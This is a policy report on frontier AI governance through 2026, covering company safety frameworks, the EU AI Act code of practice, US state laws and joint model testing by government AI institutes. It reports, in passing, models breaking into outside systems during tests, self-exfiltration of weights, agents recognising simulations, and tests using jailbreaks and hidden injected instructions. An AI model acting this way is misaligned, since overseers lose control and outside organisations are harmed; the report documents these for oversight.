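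A stronger test would be a model that works well, sells well and crosses a threshold for which the company has no adequate safeguard. The closest case is GPT-6 Astra, which crossed a threshold and went on sale once OpenAI judged its new safeguards sufficient. Only people with access to the test results can tell whether OpenAI was right.

Some of the people with such access left. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, described employee resignations and viral warnings from former researchers as part of the background to OpenAI's more cautious tone in September. That month Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening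 its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

Resignations do not prove that a company broke its framework, and people who leave in protest are not a representative sample of its staff. Robinson's departure is more revealing than most because the public relies heavily on the reports he oversaw to learn how OpenAI applies its rules. The revisions are stronger evidence, since anyone can compare the old and new texts. They suggest that a framework can constrain a company for as long as its leaders want it to, and that competition gives them reasons to rewrite it. Laws in the EU and California now attach duties to some frameworks, which may make those frameworks harder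 to abandon.

### Shared limits without a summit

If companies loosen their promises mainly because of competition, an obvious remedy is rules that apply to all of them at once. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute found that these offers depended on well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on identical and verifiable terms. The offers did not settle what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would judge.

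At a staff meeting in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. Later that month, the company argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The aim is a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI admits it cannot yet make one as rigorous for AI.

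Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants legislation. In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. He also suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control.

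On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. The limits would rise as confidence in safety grew, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary on ai-today.org, the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI did not say where the threshold should be or how a developer would pass. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to judge when a model has reached a limit.

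Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied four days later by publishing his company's perplexity figures and offering to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily manipulate it, and that relying on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

This exchange goes further than the Seoul Commitments in that OpenAI and Anthropic are debating a measure that could apply to both of them, whereas in Seoul each company agreed to write its own thresholds. But it lacks a common text like the one two governments announced in Seoul, which set a publication deadline and was signed by companies from several countries, including China. Amodei's plan depends on American lawmakers, and OpenAI's policy paper combines collective action by developers with government measures to support monitoring and international collaboration.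 The proposals for shared limits have so far come from two American companies, although the earlier offers to pause depended on Chinese developers stopping too.

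## How the Seoul promises became duties under the EU code of practice

The proposals for shared limits would need rules that bind every developer at once, and the European Union already has some for its own market. It adopted its AI Act in 2024, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break the Act's rules for the most capable models. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which includes most of what companies promised in Seoul, usually in a stricter form.

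### The duties in the AI Act

The Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk that comes with the most advanced capabilities and could do large-scale harm in the EU. Nobody can measure this risk directly, so Article 51 uses computing power as a proxy. A model is presumed to pose a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a one followed by 25 zeros. The developer then has two weeks to notify the Commission, and may argue that the model does not pose such a risk. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

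Unlike the thresholds ministers planned in Seoul, this one determines which developers have duties, not how much danger is too much.

Article 55 requires developers to evaluate their models, including by attacking them to expose weaknesses, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models and the hardware they run on from intruders. The article gives almost no detail on how to do this.

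The code details how companies can comply with their duties under the Act. Independent experts wrote it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which concerns only the few developers whose models carry systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signing is voluntary, gives a company more legal certainty and reduces its paperwork. A company that doesn't sign has the same duties and must prove its compliance some other way.

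The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

### One model's path through the code

Suppose a company that has signed the code is training a model that may turn out to be good at finding security flaws. The company first needs a safety framework. The framework must set out when staff will run quick tests during development, which levels of risk the company recognises, and what safeguards each level requires. It must also include the company's estimate of when it will build a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its models has reached.

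The company must confirm the framework at least two weeks before releasing the model. Within five business days of confirming it, the company must give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. At least once a year after release, the company must check whether the framework is still adequate and whether staff have followed it.

Next the company must identify the risks, including four that the code requires every company to consider: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also search for other risks, drawing on past incidents and on warnings from the AI Office or from bodies the Office endorses, such as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Most companies had not promised to do this search in their own frameworks.

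To analyse each risk, the company combines tests of the model with outside evidence, such as incident records and expert interviews. Some tests must be open-ended, so that evaluators can discover abilities nobody thought to look for. The company then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, using either a number or a word such as "moderate".

The company compares the result with its risk levels. For the four compulsory risks, these levels must be measurable and describe what a model can do, and at least one must be a level the model has not yet reached. The company must also leave a safety margin, because tests can miss abilities and safeguards can fail. If the risk is still too high, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going on. For the model in this example, it might filter requests for attack code or at first give access only to vetted security firms.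 It must also protect the model's weights from theft, including by company employees.

A company should give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases a model, justifying its decision to release and describing what would invalidate that justification. The report includes at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so officials can examine more than the scores. The company updates the report at least every six months for its most capable models, with a few exceptions. The AI Office can allow a company acting in good faith to deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the company sends an interim version at once.

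After release, the company gives independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. It can't retaliate against them for their findings, and it normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. This is an advance, because Stelling, Murray and colleagues had found no such promise in the companies' own frameworks.

The deadline for first reporting an incident depends on the harm. A company has two days after learning that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. A model copying its own weights out of the company's systems counts as a cybersecurity breach. The final report analysing the causes is due within 60 days of the incident being resolved.

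### The eight clauses compared

| Seoul Commitments | EU code | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assess risks throughout a model's life | Quick tests during development, a full assessment before release, monitoring afterwards | Stricter |
| 2. Set thresholds and explain them | Measurable risk levels, with forecasts of when models will pass them | Stricter, but companies still choose the levels |
| 3. Explain how to keep risk below the thresholds | Safeguards that withstand deliberate attack; a stated goal for security | Stricter, with an exemption from the security rules for models less capable than one that anyone can download |
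| 4. Do not develop or deploy a model whose risk is too high | Proceed only if the risk is acceptable; otherwise withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary | Kept, with a safety margin added |
| 5. Keep investing in the ability to manage risk | Encouragement to advance the science, in the preamble | Weakened |
| 6. Assign people and resources, and review internal rules | Responsibilities at board and executive level; a review at least once a year | Stricter |
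| 7. Publish how the company carries out its promises | Full documents for the AI Office; public summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce risk | Stricter towards the regulator, weaker towards the public |
| 8. Explain what part outsiders play | Outside evaluators take part before release, with two exceptions | Stricter |
| No equivalent | Reports of serious incidents, with deadlines | New |

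A company can go without outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it searches early and can't find anyone qualified. The second exception could become a loophole if companies are too picky about who counts as qualified, although they have to justify using it in the Model Report.

The code partly carries out the Seoul plan for thresholds. Companies can no longer rely on undefined words such as "severe" to describe the levels of the main risks. But two companies can still set different thresholds, and the chapter contains no common level of danger at which every developer must stop. Ministers in Seoul had hoped governments would work together on such a level.

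The code is firmer on stopping than the companies' recent policies. Its rule on when to proceed, like clause 4, makes no allowance for what competitors do. Anthropic signed the code in 2025 and has since dropped its own promise to pause even if competitors did not, but the code still commits it not to proceed with a model whose risk it finds unacceptable. How much that restrains Anthropic depends on how the company defines "acceptable" and whether the AI Office is willing to challenge the definition.

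The change to clause 7 is a loss for anyone outside the Commission. A company could comply while publishing only a summary, or nothing if it can show that publication is unnecessary. The code requires a company to explain every revision in a changelog, but only the AI Office is certain to see it, so outsiders may no longer be able to tell when a company weakens its framework.

### How much the code owes to Seoul

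The Seoul promises and the EU code may resemble each other because both drew on company frameworks that already existed. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the code's third draft in detail with what leading AI companies already did voluntarily. Such a comparison can establish how much the texts overlap, but not where the drafters got their ideas.

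EU governments gave the AI Act its final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the Seoul summit opened, so the duties in Article 55 cannot have come from the summit. But Article 55 doesn't mention safety frameworks. The idea that a developer should write one, set risk levels in it and tie its decisions to them entered EU rules through the code, which experts drafted after Seoul.

There is also direct evidence linking the summit commitments to the code. Article 56 of the Act requires the AI Office to take "international approaches" into account when it encourages the drafting of such codes. In their January 2025 memo, Velasco and colleagues wrote that the code and other initiatives had built on the commitments from the summits. Two of the memo's thirty contributors, Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, were leading working groups on the code at the time. The memo includes a warning that not every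 contributor agrees with every recommendation, but its statement about the code is a factual claim, and both men were well placed to object to it.

Bengio had also welcomed the Seoul Commitments in May 2024, but said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", as Tech Monitor reported. He then helped write one such measure, the EU code of practice. Other drafters also had links to the summits. Daniel Privitera was a lead writer of the science report that Bengio chaired, and Nitarshan Rajkumar had helped set up Britain's AI institute as a government adviser.

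The code's preamble and ten commitments do not cite the Seoul text, and many other people influenced the wording, so any claim that the code drew on Seoul still needs some caution. The chairs revised the code through three drafts. In *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Oliver (2025) invited written comments from participants and observers, and the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) mentions separate workshops for developers. The fairest account is that European legislators created the duties, while the method of meeting them came from companies by way of the Seoul text.

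### Who signed

The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code. Eight of them had also signed the Seoul Commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it complies on transparency and copyright.

Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Meta had made the Seoul promises and published a framework, so it apparently objected less to having a framework than to having a regulator check it against a text written by others. None of the three Chinese companies that signed in Seoul is on the list of signatories either.

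Mistral is unusual in having signed the EU code without ever publishing the framework it had promised in Seoul. If it releases a model with systemic risk, it will have to give the AI Office a framework, although the public may see only a summary.

### What the AI Office has done with its powers

The duties for new models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Developers of models released before that date have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The later deadline matters little for frontier safety because those models are now well behind the frontier.

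Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and order a company to reduce a risk. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The strongest sanction is to take a model off the market. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman told reporters that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

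The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for developers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said officials wanted to know how companies stop people or AI systems from stealing a model (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). They also asked how much access outside evaluators get and how companies monitor a model after release. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine.

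The first real test came from two incidents that summer. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face during internal tests, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The EU is investigating both companies, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing the Euronews report).

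In November the Commission questioned both companies again, asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. No fine, restriction or recall had become public by early December.

The Commission also gets scientific advice on these questions from a panel of independent experts. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents, model monitoring and self-improving AI systems, according to the European Commission. Its chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had called for separate safety channels after the Paris summit.

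#### The exemption for research

It is unclear whether the Act covers the two incidents. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Lawyers quoted in the press argue that this places the companies' internal tests outside the Commission's authority, even when a model escapes from one. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Soares (2026) found similar doubts among legal experts, days after Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a test.

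The Commission can answer that Article 55 requires developers to address risks from the "development" of a model as well as from its sale and use, and that "development" would mean little if everything before release were exempt. Article 2 also excludes testing in real-world conditions from the exemption, but the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, which fits an accidental break-in poorly.

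If the lawyers are right, the gap is serious. The code, like the Seoul Commitments, covers risks that arise during training, but the Commission might be able to enforce that part only once a model is on sale. By then, a model that escaped during testing would already have done its damage.

Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post, according to an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). But Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU under the Act.

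#### Staff and timetable

The Commission has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), and Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 people worked on AI safety. They have to judge whether long technical reports from some of the world's richest companies are credible.

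*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said enforcement was not at the level he would like. In an open letter in November, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell pointed out that the most demanding obligations depend on what developers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including how much computing power a developer has used and how its models scored in tests. The request is sensible because the amount of computing power used determines whether a developer has these duties at all.

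The EU's simplification package, the AI Omnibus, delayed other parts of the AI Act, but the Commission's authority over frontier developers began on the original date. Rules for high-risk uses of AI will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 where the AI is part of a regulated product. Frontier safety therefore fared better in the EU's turn towards competitiveness than it did at the Paris and New Delhi summits.

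### California and New York

Two American states have also turned safety frameworks into legal duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies in full to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

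SB 53 is weaker than the EU rules in most respects. California can't order a developer to withdraw a model, and a developer may loosen its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The EU regulator also sees more information than the Californian one, but SB 53 requires developers to publish more.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. The act follows the Californian model but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

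These laws matter because the largest American developers cannot easily avoid them. They also give the promise to publish a framework some legal force in the United States, where the federal government has rejected global rules.

### A regional law and a global promise

An obvious objection to treating the EU code as a successor to the Seoul promises is that the code is regional, while the promises covered frontier models wherever anyone built or used them. Twenty companies from markets on four continents made those promises.

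Supporters of the code can reply that the law applies to developers that sell models in the EU wherever they are based, as AI & Data Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains. A company usually sells much the same model everywhere, so a test or safeguard it adopts for Europe can protect people elsewhere. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the safety chapter might shape expectations for frontier AI around the world.

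Outside Europe, the EU has the most leverage over American companies, which want European customers and have offices and revenue within the Commission's reach. It has less over a developer that stays out of Europe, delays a release there or keeps its best model for internal use. A Chinese company that publishes its weights online may have European users but little in Europe for the Commission to fine. The Act also addresses harm in the EU, so a danger confined to another region could fall outside it. The Seoul promises had no such geographic limit, but nobody could enforce them.

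The EU's leaders act as if the code is not enough. Virkkunen has promised to keep seeking an international agreement on AI security despite American resistance. Uuk reports that the EU also supports a group of 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, that wants an international body to monitor AI safety. According to *New York Times* reporting that Uuk summarises, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen and her colleagues had not decided by late September whether to tighten regulation. They feared that doing so would hurt the EU economically and geopolitically if other countries did not follow. Companies have given much the same reason for loosening their own promises.

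## How the network of government AI institutes tests models together

The EU code requires companies to test their models, but regulators can compare the results only if a test gives similar answers wherever it runs. Government AI institutes have worked on this problem since 2024 through the Network, a group of ten public bodies that began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They have published three joint tests and one guide to good practice.

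### From Seoul to San Francisco

The leaders who proposed the Network at the Seoul summit set out their plan in the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024). The statement lists steps they might take, including sharing information about models, monitoring harms and safety incidents, and designing tests together, but it sets no deadline and creates no obligation. It also does not define specific goals or ways of working, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

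Germany and Italy signed in Seoul but were not founding members when the network launched, while Kenya joined without having signed. The other founding members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member.

The ten members met in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 and adopted a mission statement. Under it, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) would research the risks of advanced AI, develop common testing practices, look for shared ways to interpret results, and help countries in every region take part. Members would share the results of their own tests "as appropriate", so each could decide what to withhold.

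The mission statement is not a treaty, and it gives the Network no power over AI companies. The EU's AI Office has its own powers, but it is not required to use them when another member finds a problem.

Members divided the work into three tracks, according to slides from Korea AISI, the South Korean institute: AI-generated content, testing, and assessing the risks of advanced systems. The testing track has the fullest public record.

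### A pilot on school mathematics

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download. They used three public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. One covered school mathematics, one covered reading comprehension and included some unanswerable questions, and one was in fourteen languages. The mathematics and reading benchmarks were probably too easy for leading models, but the institutes mainly wanted to know whether they would get the same results.

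The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported that the same model scored 96.4% in mathematics in the American test, 94.8% in the British one and 89.9% in Singapore's. All three teams had shown it eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. After sharing code and reading one another's logs, they found that their software extracted the final answer in different ways and set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning. When they aligned these details, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

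For the reading comprehension test, the institutes chose to write different instructions. The American team let the model reason before answering and spent extra time refining its prompts. The model scored 82.7 out of 100 in the American test, compared with 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in Britain's. The gap came from this extra help rather than from a mistake by any institute, and the American score was closer to the model's best performance.

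A gap of nine points matters little in reading comprehension. But if a threshold for dangerous capabilities depended on a test score, two governments could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. The thresholds that ministers planned in Seoul would therefore need a common test method as well as a common cutoff.

### Ten languages and a hacking test

The next results came out at the Paris summit in February 2025. Singapore and Japan led a study of whether safeguards hold in ten languages, from English and Mandarin to Telugu and Kiswahili. Members produced more than 6,000 translated prompts on privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards).

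Singapore ran the prompts on two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in all ten languages. Australia repeated the Mandarin test and Japan the Japanese one, to see whether a slightly different computing set-up affected the results. Another AI model graded the answers, and people fluent in each language checked the grades.

Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, as Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. In several languages, including Cantonese and Kiswahili, the models sometimes warned the user and then gave part of the harmful instructions anyway. The researchers concluded that testers should adapt prompts to each culture, because literal translation is not enough.

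The automatic grader was also unreliable. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) reports that it disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. Grading with a model makes large tests affordable, but this much disagreement can change a result.

Britain led a separate test of Mistral Large's hacking ability, using 40 challenges from Cybench, a public benchmark, and a larger set from the French institute. The members agreed on prompts and software in advance, which saved them much of the debugging they had done in the pilot.

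The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) warns readers not to treat its results as a sign that any system is unsafe or fit for release.

### Agents, fraud and hacking

In July 2025, the Network published tests of agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out a task in several steps. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on hacking. The United States did not take part.

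For the fraud and leaks test, two agents received 156 tasks in each of nine languages and used simulated tools so that they could do no real damage. Some requests were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. Some requests were vague, and a safe agent should ask for clarification. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation.

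*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the larger model passed 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23%. These figures overstate the danger, because an agent could also fail by refusing an innocent request or being unable to use the tools. In English, about 30% of the innocent tasks ended in such a technical failure. The results also come from a single run in each language.

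Two other models graded the agents, and they disagreed with human reviewers on 15% to 41% of the tasks, depending on the grader and the language. They were usually too lenient. In one case, they rated a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. Some agents also seemed to detect that they were in a simulation, so they might behave differently in real use.

In the hacking test, the British institute, the Australians and the EU's AI Office ran two more models through 119 challenges, changing one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark affected the success rate most. Removing a tool or rewording the instructions made no significant difference, and letting the models produce more than a million tokens, the small pieces of text they work with, helped little.

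That last finding may already be out of date. The Network's 2026 guide refers evaluators to later British research in which larger budgets did raise success rates on hacking tasks. Advice about test settings needs regular revision because it may hold only for the models used to develop it.

| Exercise | Models | Subject | Members that ran tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Mathematics, reading, languages | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore |
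| February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Safeguards in ten languages; hacking | Singapore, United Kingdom, Australia, Japan |
| July 2025 | Not named | Fraud and leaks in nine languages; hacking | Singapore, United Kingdom, Australia, EU, France, South Korea |

The exercises improved the members' methods but revealed little about frontier risk. None covered biological weapons or loss of control, and anyone could download almost all the models tested.

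The Network also became less open about which models it had tested. In February 2025, it named two models but did not say which scores belonged to which, and in July it withheld the names altogether. CSIS had suggested that AI institutes might one day act like the American road-safety agency, whose crash-test ratings help buyers compare cars, but buyers cannot use anonymous results to compare AI models.

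### Vancouver, San Diego and Seoul

The agent tests came out when the Network's directors met in Vancouver in July 2025, alongside a machine-learning conference. The Australian Department of Industry lists attendees from every member except Kenya. Australia and Canada published a research agenda there on the risks of AI-generated content. According to Korea AISI, the Network had not settled who would chair it between the Paris summit in February and that July.

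The American institute hosted the next meeting in San Diego in December 2025. At the meeting, the Network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator. Members also discussed where they could agree on automated tests.

The institutes published a first list of agreed evaluation practices in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit, in UK AISI's post *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed that evaluators should decide what they want to measure before they start, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, state how uncertain the results are, and write the main findings so policymakers can understand them.

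They did not agree on whether every test should start from a "risk model", a theory of how the ability being tested could lead to real harm. This gap is important for frontier safety because a high score on a chemistry test, for instance, is hard to interpret without some idea of what else a person would need to make a weapon.

The members met again in Seoul in July 2026, when they completed their first best-practice document.

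### What the guide settles and leaves open

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a guide for outside organisations that test other people's models. Its listed author is NAAIMES, the initials of the renamed Network. The guide covers automatically graded tests and is mostly written for evaluators who will use existing benchmarks.

An evaluator first defines the ability to be measured and chooses a benchmark for it. The benchmark should be hard enough that the leading models don't all get similar scores, and the models should not have seen its answers in training. The evaluator then adjusts the prompts and settings to measure realistically what the model can do. As a rule of thumb, the guide recommends using 70–80% of the questions for these adjustments and saving the rest for the final score. Otherwise, the prompts may work only on the questions used to develop them.

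The guide also says evaluators should compare automatic grades with human ones, keep complete logs, and look for cheating, such as a model searching for the answers online. Several of these rules address problems that members had during the joint tests. Depending on the purpose of the test, evaluators can use identical prompts to make comparisons fairer or tailor the prompts to each model, which can reveal more about what it can do. The American and British teams could therefore still get different reading scores today, but they would have to explain the difference.

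Members left some practical questions open, including which steps a team with little money should prioritise and whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice. They also don't know how to tell whether a model has recognised a test when its output doesn't mention it.

Some institutes have since offered partial answers, which UK AISI summarises in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The French institute advises small teams to start from the decision that a test will inform. In ISED Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian institute favours sharing aims and methods but withholding details that could help someone misuse a model, such as test questions about biological weapons.

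The guide leaves out many of the methods that matter most for frontier safety. It does not cover agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, or tests of how a model is inclined to behave, which are relevant to loss of control. It also excludes studies of whether a model helps people do something they otherwise could not, such as make a weapon. Members may cover these subjects later and plan to focus on agents next.

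### How much changed besides the name

| | Founding mission, November 2024 | Since December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Advance AI safety and help governments understand risks | Build shared ways to measure what advanced AI can do |
| Testing | Common practices, possibly with joint tests | A guide for outside evaluators; no joint test published by October 2026 |
| Interpreting results | A shared approach, as one of four priorities | Outside the scope of the first guide |
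| Wider participation | Engagement with countries in every region | The same ten members; advice to test in different languages and cultures |

The UK government announced the network's new name in a press release titled *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The word "safety" appears there only in the old name, and "risk" does not appear. British officials instead emphasised public trust, which they said would help people and businesses adopt AI. Britain and the United States had already removed "safety" from the names of their own institutes.

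The American institute gave more political reasons for taking part. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), it wants technical practices that promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The institute also said the members' preliminary consensus reflected much of its own work, and the Network's guide builds on its draft guidance. The United States therefore kept considerable influence over the Network's methods, despite missing the agent tests.

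The work itself changed less. Members had presented the joint tests as research on methods since the pilot, so "a network devoted to measurement" fairly describes what they were already doing. The argument about trust also dates back to at least 2024, when the head of the American institute told CSIS that safety promotes trust, which promotes adoption.

Two parts of the original plan have nevertheless faded. Members published three joint tests in the Network's first eight months, but Adan and colleagues found none after that. The last appeared five months before the Network changed its name, so the new name probably reflected a change already under way. The first guide also explains how to produce a score, but not how to decide whether that score indicates danger.

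### Who runs the tests and who can act on them

Members have unequal roles. Adan and colleagues examined what each institute did in the three exercises and found that the institutes leading the work also ran the models. Kenya and Canada have no documented role in running the models. Kenya wrote new tasks for the agent tests, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring method. Kenya's institute has permanent staff and a multi-year mandate, but no documented computing resources of its own.

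Money does not fully explain this pattern, since Canada is a rich country, and the published reports may omit some of the work. But the division matters in practice because Kiswahili was among the languages in which automatic graders were least reliable, and the Kenyan experts who could best spot the errors had no documented way to rerun the test.

Access to unreleased models is even more uneven, because it depends on arrangements between a company and an individual institute. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until American officials had reviewed them. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), citing the *Telegraph*, reported that the administration reversed this decision within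 weeks and that American developers could again give Britain early access. The request had interrupted the work of the British institute, which coordinates the Network, and the Network had no rule against it.

Members also have no duty to tell one another what they find. The leaders in Seoul had suggested monitoring safety incidents together, but the mission statement omits this. When models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems in 2026, an institute that learned the details could decide for itself whether to share them.

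If the British institute found that a new model could carry out a major cyberattack without human help, it could warn the developer, its own government and the other members. The Network could not delay the model's release, but the EU could still use its own powers, and companies that signed the EU's code would have to consider a warning from the Network. The joint tests have not produced such a warning, and members have avoided judging whether any model is safe to release.

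Governments that want an international oversight body are also asking for mandatory testing, which goes beyond shared methods. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for such testing of frontier AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The Network could help design the tests, but governments would still have to give someone the authority to demand access to a model and act on the results.

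## How the UK and US turned frontier risk into national security work

In June 2026, the American government issued an order that led Anthropic to take its two most powerful models offline for almost three weeks. The Network cannot issue such an order. American officials justified theirs on national security grounds. Britain and the United States had both begun to describe frontier risk in those terms in 2025, when they renamed their AI institutes.

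### What changed at the British institute

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. He announced the change at the Munich Security Conference, three days after the Paris summit closed.

The institute had started with a broad remit and plenty of money. Kraus's *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (2025) recounts that the government announced £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became the institute, and that the institute pledged to study bias and misinformation. Its staff tested for chemical, biological and cyber risks, but also examined whether models could manipulate people and how they affected society. Rachovitsa's *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* calls it the only well-resourced institute of its kind, with the largest team in the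 world.

Kyle narrowed the institute's remit. In the press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government announced that the institute would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The institute would also work with the defence ministry's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that his department would deal with bias through other programmes.

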